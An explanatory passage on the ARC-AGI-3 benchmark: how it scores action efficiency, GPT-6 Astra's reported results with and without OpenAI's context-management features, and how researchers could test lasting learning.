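The most prominent test of how well AI systems learn something unfamiliar is ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It follows his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The test consists of simple video games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game adds complications over several levels.

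The score depends on how many actions the player takes. Under the rules at launch, the foundation had people play each game for the first time and used the second-best player's number of actions as the human baseline. A system that completes a level receives:

score = (human baseline ÷ actions the system took)², up to a maximum of 100%

If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 25 scores 64%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. A system that tries everything until something works therefore scores almost nothing. People could solve all the games, but a typical person would not score 100%, because the baseline comes from an unusually efficient player.

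The best language models scored below 1% at launch. In September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's input. On the standard test, a model that completed every level but used a quarter more actions than the baseline would also score about 62.7%.

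Managing the input can matter this much because a player has to remember what it has worked out. Suppose a model concludes after ten moves that a key changes shape when it crosses a blue tile. If the testing software passes on only the earlier screens and moves, the model has to work out the rule again before its next action, and it may reach a different answer. If the software also passes on the model's reasoning, the model can build on the rule and plan several moves ahead. OpenAI's features can preserve earlier reasoning and condense it when the input gets too long. Since Astra's weights were the same in both tests, the 37-point difference supports Amodei's view that better use of the input can fill many of the gaps. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models.

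Neither score measures lasting learning. Astra's parameters were the same after the games as before, and in a new session without notes it would have to discover the same rules again. The test also could not detect catastrophic forgetting or loss of plasticity, which occur only when weights change. Researchers could test lasting learning by teaching a system one game in January and many others over the following months, then returning to the first in June. The system would have to remember the first game and still learn new ones as quickly as it did at the start. An employer would want the same from new staff, and would not care whether an AI system stored its knowledge in its weights or in good notes.
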